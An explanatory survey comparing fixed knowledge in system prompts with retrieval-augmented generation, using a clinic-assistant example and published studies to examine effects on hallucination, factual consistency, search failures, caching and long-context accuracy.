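# Fixed Knowledge in System Prompts Versus Retrieval: Effects on Hallucination and Factual Consistency

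## What is being compared

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to continue it with a useful reply. The facts in a reply can come from the model's training, from text that the developer wrote beforehand and puts in front of every conversation, or from passages that a search finds in a collection after the question arrives. The second method is called *fixed context* (or static knowledge injection), and the third is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A bank or hospital that builds an assistant can rarely rely on training alone, because the training data contained little or nothing about its own prices and rules, so it can use a fixed context or RAG to supply them. The choice can affect how often the assistant *hallucinates*, which means presenting as fact something that is false or that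 the available evidence does not support.

### The model and its text

A model takes in text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) describes how the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using a very large set of numbers called *weights*. In each layer, the weights convert every token into three vectors (lists of numbers) called a query, a key and a value. The layer's output at position i is an average of the values at all positions j up to i, with each value counted in proportion to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. A token whose key matches the current query therefore has a large influence even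 if it is thousands of tokens back, so one line in a long background text can determine an answer.

Keys and values depend only on what came earlier in the text, so the software can store them in a *key-value cache*, and the model does not have to process the same opening text again. The cache's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite 84 gigabytes for a single question to Meta's LLaMA 70B over a text of 128,000 tokens. The *context window* is the most text that a model can handle at once, and in 2025 they reported windows of 100,000 to a million tokens for current models.

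In training, developers run the model on a great deal of text and adjust its weights a little at a time, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. *Fine-tuning* is further training of this sort on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The weights don't change when the model is in use, so, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cortex*, text in the prompt can improve a model's answers, but the improvement may vanish when the text is removed.

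The *system message*, or system prompt, is text that the developer places before the conversation. In the arithmetic above, it is just more tokens at the front. The model treats it as standing instructions and background because it was trained to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers the company's own rules and the instructions of developers and users. Under the first version of those rules, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the developer's message overrides the user's where the two conflict. System messages can also contain facts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps supply a system message at the start of every conversation, partly to provide up-to-date information about its models and products. One published version includes a short fixed context, a list of Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5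 and Haiku 4.5 with the exact identifiers a programmer would type.

Suppose a small clinic wants an assistant on its website that knows 200 facts, covering opening hours, prices, which staff work on which days, and rules such as how late a patient may cancel. At about 25 tokens each, the facts take up 5,000 tokens, only 5% of a 100,000-token context window, so the clinic can either put them all in the system prompt or retrieve them as needed. One of the facts is "Saturday: 9:00 to 13:00", and a patient asks when the clinic closes on Saturday. A model that answers *closed-book*, from its weights alone with no supplied text or search, was almost certainly not trained on this clinic's timetable. If it guesses, noon would sound as plausible as the correct answer, one o'clock.

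### Four places for a fixed text

The clinic's simplest option is to paste all 200 facts into the system message of an existing model. The text then affects the model **only during use, through the prompt**. The patient's question comes after the 200 facts, and the model gives most weight to the Saturday line and replies 13:00. It has not been trained on this particular text, so it relies on a general ability to answer from whatever is in its prompt. When the hours change, someone edits one line and the next conversation has the new time.

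A developer can also put the text **in the system message in both training and use**. The clinic fine-tunes the model on sample conversations that all begin with the 200 facts, and keeps the same facts in the system message afterwards. The patient again hears 13:00, but that answer alone does not show whether fine-tuning made the model better at using the text or stored "13:00" in the weights. The difference shows when the clinic changes the line to 15:00 without retraining, because the text and the weights may then disagree, which researchers call a *knowledge conflict*.

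The text can also be **in the prompt only during training**. In context distillation, the developer trains a model that doesn't see the text to match the output probabilities of one that does. The trained model then receives the patient's question without any facts in the prompt, and has to produce 13:00 from its weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a prompt of sample conversations.

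In the remaining arrangement, **a learned prefix replaces the text**. Eyuboglu and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train a small set of keys and values, which they call a cartridge, to use in place of the text's key-value cache. They first trained the cartridge to predict the text, and it memorised the text perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model became worse at answering varied questions. So they had the model generate conversations about the text and trained the cartridge until the model's probabilities matched those it gave with the text in its context. On benchmarks that pair one long text, of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, with many questions, the cartridge matched the quality of supplying the text while using 38.6 times less memory.

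If the clinic used a cartridge, the patient's question would follow vectors that no person can read, and the Saturday hours would survive only as well as the training preserved them. Cartridges seem to be weakest on figures. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on calculations from the tables in company earnings reports. It scored 66.8% with the right report in the prompt, 62.7% with a cartridge half the report's length, and 23.0% with one a hundredth of the length. Short technical notes lost almost nothing at the same hundredfold compression, but a price list is more like an earnings table. Hardalov and colleagues also note that if a whole collection shares one cartridge, changing one document means encoding everything again. They instead give each document its own cartridge and use a search to pick which ones to load, which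 blurs the line between fixed text and retrieval. The clinic would save at most 5,000 tokens, so a cartridge would probably not be worth the effort.

### Retrieval, step by step

*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) follows the usual division of a RAG system into two parts: a retriever, which finds information in an outside collection, and a generator, normally a language model, which writes the reply. Most of the retriever's work happens before the user asks a question.

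Retrieval starts with a program that cuts the documents into passages short enough to search and to insert into the prompt. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Short passages isolate a fact but can omit the context that shows what it applies to. If the clinic's Saturday line were under the heading "Summer timetable" and the program cut between them, the search would later return the time without the season.

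Next, an encoder, itself a small trained model, turns each passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software stores these vectors in an index built for fast lookup. When the patient's question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector too. The search finds the passages z whose vectors d(z) have the largest inner product with the question's vector q(x). In Lewis and colleagues' design, the probability of a passage is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)). An older method scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. On a set of real search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues got 44.0% of answers exactly right with learned vectors and 31.8% with word matching, but word matching did slightly better on a fact-checking task full of proper names.

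Ranking puts the candidates in order and keeps the best few. Lewis and colleagues kept five or ten during training. Some systems then reorder the list with a slower model that processes the question and each passage together, but theirs did not. The order matters for the clinic because the system may pass on only the top three passages, and "Saturday" may also appear in lines about vaccinations and parking.

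The software then inserts the passages into the context window with the question, today usually all in one prompt. One of the two original designs instead ran the generator separately on each of the top passages. It approximated the probability of an answer y to a question x by summing p(z|x)·p(y|x,z) over those passages, where p(z|x) is how relevant passage z seemed and p(y|x,z) is how likely the answer was given that passage.

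Last, the model answers. If the search returned the Saturday line, the model is in nearly the same position as with the fixed text, except that it sees three lines instead of 200, and it replies 13:00. If the search returned the lines on vaccinations, parking and the cancellation rule, the model can *abstain*, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know, or it can guess. A fixed text with all 200 facts cannot fail in this way because it always includes the Saturday line, though the model may still overlook or misread it. A fixed text can fail in *coverage*, the share of users' questions whose answers it contains. If nobody wrote down the holiday hours, they are missing from every conversation.

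### Origins

Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. They argued that people cannot easily revise what a model has stored in its weights or see where its answers came from, but can read and replace a search index. Earlier systems had combined search with language models, mostly to pick out a span of an existing document as the answer. Lewis and colleagues connected a search index to a model that writes its own sentences, and fine-tuned that model together with the question encoder.

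Fixed background text has an older history in chatbots. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid people to hold 10,907 conversations in character, with each speaker working from a profile of at least five short sentences. They then trained models with the profile supplied, in the simplest version by putting it before the conversation. The profile changed between conversations, so the models had to learn to use profiles in general, which differs somewhat from the clinic example. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) used Wikipedia passages instead of profiles. In 22,311 human dialogues, one speaker saw passages found by word matching and chose a sentence to base each reply on. The models learned to do the same, a form of retrieval followed by generation that was given its name two years later.

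### Truth and consistency

Suppose the clinic starts closing at noon on Saturdays and nobody edits the text. The patient asks when it closes, the assistant replies 13:00, and the patient finds the door locked. The answer is false, but it has full *factual consistency*, meaning that it agrees with the supplied text. The problem is *staleness*, which means that the text contains a fact that was true when someone wrote it but no longer is. Now suppose another patient asks about Christmas Day, which the text doesn't mention, and the assistant correctly replies that the clinic is closed. Nothing in the text supports that answer, and an assistant that fills gaps this way will reply just as firmly about 27 December, when the clinic may well be open.

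Both cases appear in the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, who listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. With the 2018 index, it named 68% of the 2018 office-holders correctly. With the 2016 index, it named 4% of the 2018 office-holders correctly but 70% of the 2016 ones, so most of the failure came from the age of the text. The other case appeared on search-engine questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, where the system was still right 11.8% of the time. Those answers count as successes in a test of truth but would fail a test of consistency.

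Researchers have not agreed on terms for hallucination, and they use "factual hallucination" in opposite senses. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and counted anything the article did not support as a hallucination. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what is in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add something from outside it, and they used "factual hallucination" for content that is absent from the article but true. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. For those models, which are now very old, lack of support was therefore a fairly good sign that a claim was false. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, use "factual hallucination" for an answer that is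 wrong and "grounding violation" for an answer that the document collection does not support, whether or not it is right.

Their own test shows how much the two can differ in current products. They asked three commercial RAG systems 18 questions, three times each, using a document collection that did not contain the answers. Google's system answered 53 of the 54 times and was correct 33 times. OpenAI's answered 12 times and was correct 6 times, and the system of CustomGPT.ai, the authors' employer, answered 9 times and was correct 6 times. These questions were about public facts, which may well have been in the models' training data. The clinic's holiday hours are not in any model's training data, so the share of answers that happen to be correct should be much smaller there.

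Abstentions also complicate the count. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that an admission of uncertainty should never count as a hallucination. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the two should be kept separate, and 4 had done so in their own work. If the clinic's assistant tells a patient that it does not have the Christmas hours and gives the telephone number, some published measures would count that reply as the same kind of error as inventing a time.

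## The case for retrieving facts when a question arrives

The clinic's 200 facts fit easily into a prompt, but many collections are too large. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,195 web documents averaging about 5,200 words, or more than 500 million words in all. A million-token context window would hold well under 1% of that text. With retrieval, the model processes only a few passages at a time.

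Lewis and colleagues argued that a search index is easier to correct than a model's weights, and this is still a large part of the case for retrieval. *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Stenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes continual updating of a model as costly and inefficient. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that fine-tuning is often impossible because it requires the weights, which the owners of many commercial models do not release. Even with the weights, fine-tuning can make the model worse at things it could already do. With a search index, the clinic can change the price of a flu vaccination by replacing one line and computing one new vector. These are arguments against storing facts in the weights, but not against storing them in a system message, which can be edited just as quickly.

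Retrieval also lets readers check an answer against the passages the model received, because the system records them and can display them beside the answer. The record doesn't show which passages the model relied on, so a link under an answer doesn't establish that the answer came from the linked passage.

### Early experiments

The first studies of retrieval and hallucination mostly compared retrieval with supplying no text. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned BART-Large, a model with 400 million weights, which is very small by current standards, on the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations. One version replied from its weights, and others searched all of Wikipedia before each reply. Researchers from the lab running the study judged 100 replies on topics that the training conversations had not covered. They counted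 a reply as a hallucination if any of it was factually incorrect, whether or not it agreed with the retrieved passage. The version without retrieval hallucinated in 68.2% of its replies and the best version with retrieval in 7.9%.

When that best version received 25 documents instead of five, the rate rose to 19.8%, and a second design's rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%. Shuster and colleagues concluded that adding documents can do subtle harm. Five years later, Tang and colleagues still list this as a problem, because models tend to overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

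In one exchange in the study, retrieval prevented invented facts but not an outdated one. When a user brought up the footballer Thierry Henry, the plain model replied falsely that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. The best retrieval model gave his correct birth year, 1977, but called him the current manager of Monaco. The study's copy of Wikipedia dated from his time in that job, which he had since left.

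In *Establishing Performance Baselines in Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation and System Prompting*, Dodgson, Lin and colleagues (2024) later found a similar advantage with GPT-3.5. They asked 100 questions about a cryptocurrency project, most of them about events after the model's training data ended. Retrieval did best, followed by fine-tuning and then the unmodified model, and adding a system prompt improved all three. The researchers used default settings throughout, and the retrieval tool came from the company that employed most of them. Neither study is much evidence of how often a current model with search hallucinates, and such systems still invent things, for example in legal research.

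Retrieval can also help when a model has to use names that exist. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) describes a product from the software company ServiceNow that turns a written request into a workflow, a series of automatic steps such as logging an issue and emailing its owner. Listing every possible step in the prompt was impractical because there are tens of thousands, and every customer can add more. Instead, the system searches for steps and database tables that might fit the request and puts their names in the system message. Béchard and Marquez Ayala fine-tuned the model with such suggestions in its prompt, so it learned to copy from them.

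A hallucination here was any step or table in the finished workflow that did not exist. On 157 requests typed by expert users, four sizes of the StarCoderBase model, fine-tuned without retrieval, invented 14% to 16% of steps and 19% to 21% of tables. With retrieval, all four invented less than 7.5% of steps and less than 4.5% of tables. On requests from other customers' systems, the chosen model invented 6.6% of tables with retrieved suggestions and 42.8% without them. The 42.8% figure probably overstates the need for retrieval, because the model was trained with suggestions and then tested without them.

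Retrieval reduced invented names but did not make the workflows much better. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap between its steps and the correct ones was 0.669 without retrieval and 0.672 with it, although the model got the event that starts the workflow exactly right more often (66.4%, up from 54.7%). One published error helps explain the small gain. A user wanted a message sent on Slack, but the search failed to suggest the Slack step, so the model used a general notification step instead. Because that step exists, the mistake doesn't count as a hallucination. The suggestions in training had always included every uncommon step the workflow needed, but in use the search found only about three quarters of the right steps.

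### Retrieval against training on new facts

A developer with new facts could also train the model on them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared this with retrieval. They tested three open models, each with about 7 billion weights, on events that happened after the models' training data ended. They split Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States into pieces of 200 tokens. For each piece, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 separately wrote two questions with four options, for a total of over 10,000 questions. The questions are *multi-hop*, meaning that the answer depends on combining several facts. But each question came from a single piece of text, so one retrieved passage could often contain all the facts needed, which would be harder to find if they were scattered over several documents.

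For the retrieval test, a vector search picked 20 passages, a second model reordered them, and the best four went into the prompt with three worked examples. For training on raw text, the models learned to predict the event articles token by token. For supervised fine-tuning, they learned from multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked. The table gives the accuracy Yang and colleagues found on the 2024 events, where random guessing would score 25%.

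| Model | Alone | Trained on raw text | With retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k removes the lucky guesses, and gives about 10% for Llama-7B-Instruct alone, 19% after training on raw text and 67% with retrieval. The raw-text training was fairly light, since it changed only small add-on matrices and left the original weights frozen. Heavier training might have stored more, but the gap between training and retrieval is still very large.

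Supervised fine-tuning scored highest for every model, but this does not clearly show that it put more knowledge into the weights. The fine-tuned models trained on DeepSeek's questions and were tested on GPT-4's questions about the same events. They may well have learned facts from the training questions, because two questions about the same 200 tokens often overlap. They may also have learned what the correct option tends to look like in a machine-written question. In addition, they answered through a classification head, an extra final layer trained to score each option, whereas the models in the other three columns had no training on the task and chose the letter with the highest next-token probability.

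The same fine-tuning raised Llama-7B-Instruct from about 40% to 86% on the general-science part of QASC, an older test whose facts were probably already in the models' training data. That suggests much of the gain came from learning the task rather than new facts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can mix the two effects. A cleaner test would fine-tune the models on questions about another year's events and measure how much of the gain remained.

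These accuracies cannot be converted into hallucination rates, because the models had to choose a letter. They could not abstain, and they never wrote a sentence in which they might have invented a name or a date. Yang and colleagues found evidence favouring retrieval over light training on raw text, but they did not compare retrieval with a fixed text in the prompt.

### When the search misses

The main objection to retrieval is that the search can miss the right passage or return a wrong one that looks right. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant, "How much is a B12 shot?" The price list includes "Vitamin B12 injection: £35", along with prices for vitamin D, iron and flu injections. All four lines give injection prices, so the encoder assigns them similar vectors, and the B12 line ranks fourth by a small margin. The system passes only the top three lines to the model. The model should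 reply that it does not have the B12 price, but because "Vitamin D injection: £45" closely resembles what the patient asked for, it replies that the injection costs £45. The patient could discover the mistake by opening the source, but most people would not bother.

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to the way a standard system searches only once, before the model has done any reasoning. The model cannot retrieve another passage if the first ones are useless, so an error in the search passes straight into the answer.

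Accuracy can fall sharply when a search misses the relevant documents. The 830 questions in Chen and colleagues' test are deliberately hard to search for, and the models had no limit on the number of searches. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% correctly with keyword search, 35.4% with a strong vector search, and 93.5% when it received the right documents directly. Most of its errors therefore came from not finding the right documents, and relatively few from misreading them. GPT-5 did better with keyword search, but it also improved with vector search, from 55.9% to 70.1%.

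### Making the search better

Developers can train a model to resist wrong passages, but most remedies try to improve the search. A common one combines the results of two searches. As Tang and colleagues explain, vector search handles paraphrase well but is less reliable for rare tokens such as names and codes, while keyword search is better with rare tokens and worse with paraphrase. Keyword search would put the clinic's B12 line first, because hardly any other line contains "B12". It would do badly on "What if I can't make it tomorrow?", which may share no words with the cancellation rule.

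The usual way to combine the two lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + r) for each list, where r is the passage's rank in that list. The B12 line, first by keywords and fourth by vectors, scores 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.032. If the vitamin D line is first by vectors but twentieth by keywords, it scores 1/61 + 1/80, or about 0.029. The B12 line now ranks higher and reaches the model.

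A system can then rerank the combined list. A reranking model processes "B12" and "vitamin D" together, so it can detect a difference that is easily lost when each line is encoded as a separate vector.

Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, tested these remedies on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. The right document was among the top five for 58.7% of questions with vector search, 64.4% with keyword search, 69.5% with both combined and 81.6% with reranking as well. Adding a short machine-written summary to each document before indexing gained two or three points. Such a summary would also help with the clinic's Saturday line if the line had lost its "Summer timetable" heading. Another popular technique, in which a model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for passages resembling it, lowered vector search to 54.4%. Akarsu and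 colleagues attribute the drop to made-up figures in the imaginary answers, so here hallucination harmed the search before the final answer was written.

The effect on answers was smaller. GPT-4.1-mini answered 25.7% of questions correctly with vector search, 25.1% with keyword search and 28.2% with the two combined. Keyword search had found the right document more often than vector search but led to slightly fewer correct answers. Even when given the right document, GPT-4.1-mini answered only 35.0% correctly, and the newer GPT-5.4 answered 40.3%. The benchmark's original results were 72% to 79% under that condition, so the marking or the prompts may explain part of the low scores. Akarsu and colleagues did not report answer accuracy for reranked search, their best method, so its effect on answers is unknown.

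Combining searches can also make the results of individual queries worse. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) tested combined search on seven collections. With their main encoder, the best combination method beat vector search on average in every collection, but it ranked relevant documents lower than vector search alone did on 8% to 21% of queries. On three collections where reranking improved the overall results, it repaired most of the queries that combination had hurt but hurt others, and the total number of hurt queries fell in only one collection. They measured rankings, not generated answers, and when a model receives ten passages, it may make little difference to the answer whether the right one is second or fourth.

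The most ambitious remedy is to let the model run the search as an agent, deciding what to look for and whether to look again. Given the three wrong prices, an agent could search for "B12" and find the line, but only if it noticed that vitamin D was not the answer, which the model failed to do before. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) found that their agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then received were ones it had already retrieved. On a score out of 100 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the list, plain search got 45.5, search with reranking got 48.0, and the agent got 43.9. The agent was better than a fixed procedure at rewording questions before a search, scoring 55.6 against 52.8 on a different mix of tests. It also cost up to 3.6 times as much.

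Stronger models with better tools have done considerably better. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) tested agents on Chen and colleagues' questions using only keyword search. The original agents received only the top five results of each search. Hsu, Yang and Lin adjusted the keyword scoring for long documents, retrieved up to 1,000 results at a time, and let the agent page through them and choose which to open. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above its score with vector search in the original setup, and the cost of the whole test fell from about $400 to $95. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. Its searches returned 94.7% of the documents needed, but it looked at excerpts from only 73.6% of them, so a good part of the remaining difficulty was choosing what to read. Training a retriever specifically for search agents can also help. The one described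 in *Agentic-R* (2026) beat the next best by about 3.2 points with its developers' own agent and by about 2 points with two others.

Searching well gets harder as the collection grows, which weakens the argument about size. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports that, on 100 of the same questions, one agent's score fell from 84% to 79% and another's from 78% to 69% when the collection grew from 100,000 documents to a million. A five-point drop is only five questions here, but Li and colleagues would expect scores to fall, since a larger collection contains more passages that resemble the right one.

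## The case for putting a fixed text in the prompt

If the clinic puts all 200 facts in the prompt, no search can miss the B12 line. In September 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* recommended this for any collection under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. In the same article's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, a standard vector search left 5.7% of the relevant documents out of its top 20 passages. With keyword search, reranking and a machine-written note on each passage's context added, the system still missed 1.9%.

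A fixed text also gives the model the same 200 facts in every conversation, and the clinic's staff can read all of them. Search results depend on how a patient words the question, so "How much is a B12 shot?" and "What do you charge for vitamin B12?" may return different lines and lead to different quoted prices. A fixed text should therefore make answers more consistent, though the main comparisons of the two methods did not measure that. It should also help with questions that depend on several facts, because one search may find the price of an injection but not the rule about who can have it.

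### Processing the text only once

The obvious objection is that the model has to process 200 facts to answer a question about one. *APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives an example in which a model takes 17 seconds to process 128,000 tokens of context and 6 seconds to write a 256-token reply.

A key-value cache avoids most of this work because the same text opens every conversation. If the text has 5,000 tokens and a question has 20, the model processes 20 new tokens instead of 5,020. It compares about 100,000 pairs of queries and keys in each layer instead of 12.6 million. After the reply, the software deletes the entries for that conversation and keeps the entries for the fixed text for the next patient.

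Retrieved passages are harder to cache than a fixed text because a passage's keys and values depend on the text before it. Ten passages can appear in 3.6 million orders, and each order produces different values. A system can cache every passage separately and join the pieces, but *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) reports that this lowers answer quality. Yang, Chen and Chen's method of correcting the joined caches kept 98% of normal performance on retrieval tasks. A fixed text needs no correction, but when someone edits a line, the software has to recompute everything from that line onward. The clinic should therefore put the facts that change most often near the end.

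The cache still takes up memory, and the model still has to attend to the whole text for every token it writes. *CoinRAG* (2026) describes the memory overhead of preloading an entire collection as severe. Developers who rent a model pay by the token instead, and Anthropic advertises savings of up to 90% from caching. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI charged higher rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for prompts above 200,000, while Anthropic charged its standard rate up to a million.

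### Cache-augmented generation

*Don't Do RAG* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a short paper published at a web conference in 2025, reports the best-known experiment in favour of this approach. It calls the method *cache-augmented generation* and tests it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

The questions came from SQuAD and HotPotQA, two older collections based on Wikipedia. Each SQuAD answer is in a single passage, while HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents. Chan and colleagues made three test sets from each collection, ranging from 3 to 64 documents and from 21,000 to 85,000 tokens. They used only questions that belonged to the chosen documents. One system had all the documents in a cache. The others gave the same model the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 passages from a keyword search or a vector search.

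They scored answers with BERTScore, which turns the words of an answer and a reference answer into vectors, matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other answer, and averages the similarities. A higher score means the answer more closely resembles the reference. The table shows the best result for each kind of search.

| Test set | Documents | Tokens | Whole text, cached | Keyword search | Vector search |
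|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, small | 16 | 21,000 | 0.7951 | 0.7676 | 0.7582 |
| HotPotQA, medium | 32 | 43,000 | 0.7821 | 0.7633 | 0.7432 |
| HotPotQA, large | 64 | 85,000 | 0.7407 | 0.7535 | 0.7409 |
| SQuAD, small | 3 | 21,000 | 0.7695 | 0.7616 | 0.7586 |
| SQuAD, medium | 4 | 32,000 | 0.7383 | 0.7301 | 0.7310 |
| SQuAD, large | 7 | 50,000 | 0.7734 | 0.7658 | 0.7590 |

Putting the whole text in the prompt scored highest on five of the six test sets. On SQuAD, its lead was less than 0.01 at every length. On HotPotQA, it led by 0.0275 on the smallest set but lost to keyword search by 0.0128 on the largest. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that Llama 3.1 8B can use only about 32,000 tokens effectively, so it is not surprising that the advantage disappeared at 85,000. The retrieval systems were fairly basic, with no reranking and no combination of the two search methods, but the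 comparison slightly favoured retrieval because it used the best of several settings, picked after the scores were known.

On the largest HotPotQA set, the model answered in 2.26 seconds with the cache and 92.08 seconds without it. But retrieval was faster still when it supplied only three passages, at 0.67 seconds with keyword search and 1.35 with vector search. The keyword search took less than a thousandth of a second, so skipping it saved almost no time. Even on the smallest set, keyword search with three passages was slightly faster than the cache, at 0.74 seconds against 0.85.

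This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. By design, the preloaded documents contained every answer, so the experiment did not test how the model handles questions the text cannot answer. The scoring also did not measure hallucination. If the reference answer is "The clinic closes at 13:00", the false answer "The clinic closes at 15:00" shares nearly all its words and would score well, probably better than "I don't know". The lead of 0.0275 therefore does not show how many false answers the fixed text prevented. Chan and colleagues also reported no closed-book score, although the model may have learned some of these Wikipedia facts in training.

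They recommend the method for small companies' internal documents, FAQs and call centres. The clinic fits that description well, since its 5,000-token text is less than a quarter the size of their smallest test set.

### Why longer prompts can lower accuracy

A fixed text guarantees that the right fact is in the prompt, but the model still has to find it and use it. One difficulty is that the attention weights on all the tokens add up to one. Suppose the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d for the right token is 10 higher than the score for each of n other tokens. Its weight is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n), which is 82% with 5,000 other tokens and 18% with 100,000. Real models have many layers and can learn to separate the scores further, so this calculation shows only why length could be a problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* adds that training data usually contains more short texts than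 long ones, which gives models less practice at connecting distant tokens.

Position can also matter, though whether models overlook the middle of a long input seems to depend on the task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, by hiding a sentence at 11 positions in a long text. The sentence's position made no notable difference to whether the models could answer a question about it. When the models had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, they placed the odd word most accurately if it came near the start.

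Similar but wrong passages lowered accuracy more. In one of Chroma's tests, the model had to report the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The researchers added sentences about advice from a professor, or from a classmate in high school. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. The clinic's price list has the same problem, because the lines for vitamin D and iron injections are always in the prompt next to the one for B12. A search that works well would leave out at least some of them.

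Chroma, which sells retrieval software, also tested models on 306 questions about past chats. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did better with the short version. That version represents a search that never fails, so the result shows the most that retrieval could gain. Not all the extra errors with the full history were hallucinations. The Claude models had the largest gap between the two versions, mainly because they abstained more often with the full history. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not contain two dates that were there.

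A longer prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can find the facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put unrelated essays between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the essays with blank space, and when they blocked the model from attending to the filler. Moving the information to just before the question did not prevent the drop.

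The loss varied widely between models and tasks. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics problems, 2.1 on general knowledge and none on adding three numbers from a list, while Gemini gained 7.7 points on the mathematics problems. Many of these tasks involve reasoning, but a question about Saturday's closing time requires very little. Du and colleagues suggest having the model first recite the relevant passages and then answer from a new, shorter prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-text benchmark by up to 4%.

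### Measurements on newer models

Simple lookups in very long prompts have become quite reliable. The software vendor CodingFleet (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found a single planted fact in a million tokens 96% of the time and Gemini 3 found it 99% of the time. In a harder test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% at 512,000 to a million tokens. CodingFleet gives 74.0% for GPT-5.5 but only 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was newer than Opus 4.6. A developer who relies on a very long fixed text should therefore test it again after changing models, even when the new model is supposed to be better.

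These tests measure whether a model can find information in the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) also measured how often models invent information that the text doesn't contain. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database, so their contents were known exactly, and put them all in the prompt. Some questions were about people or things that did not exist, or details that the documents left out. Any specific answer to one of these questions counted as a fabrication.

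The best of 35 open models, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and 3.19% at 128,000. The median model fabricated answers to about 25% at 32,000 tokens. Only 11 models could process the 200,000-token test. The best of them, Qwen3 Next 80B, had a rate of 10.25%, up from 7.04% at the shortest length, while GLM 4.6 rose from the same 7.04% to 69.53%. Roig chose the most favourable randomness setting for each model, so rates in ordinary use could be higher.

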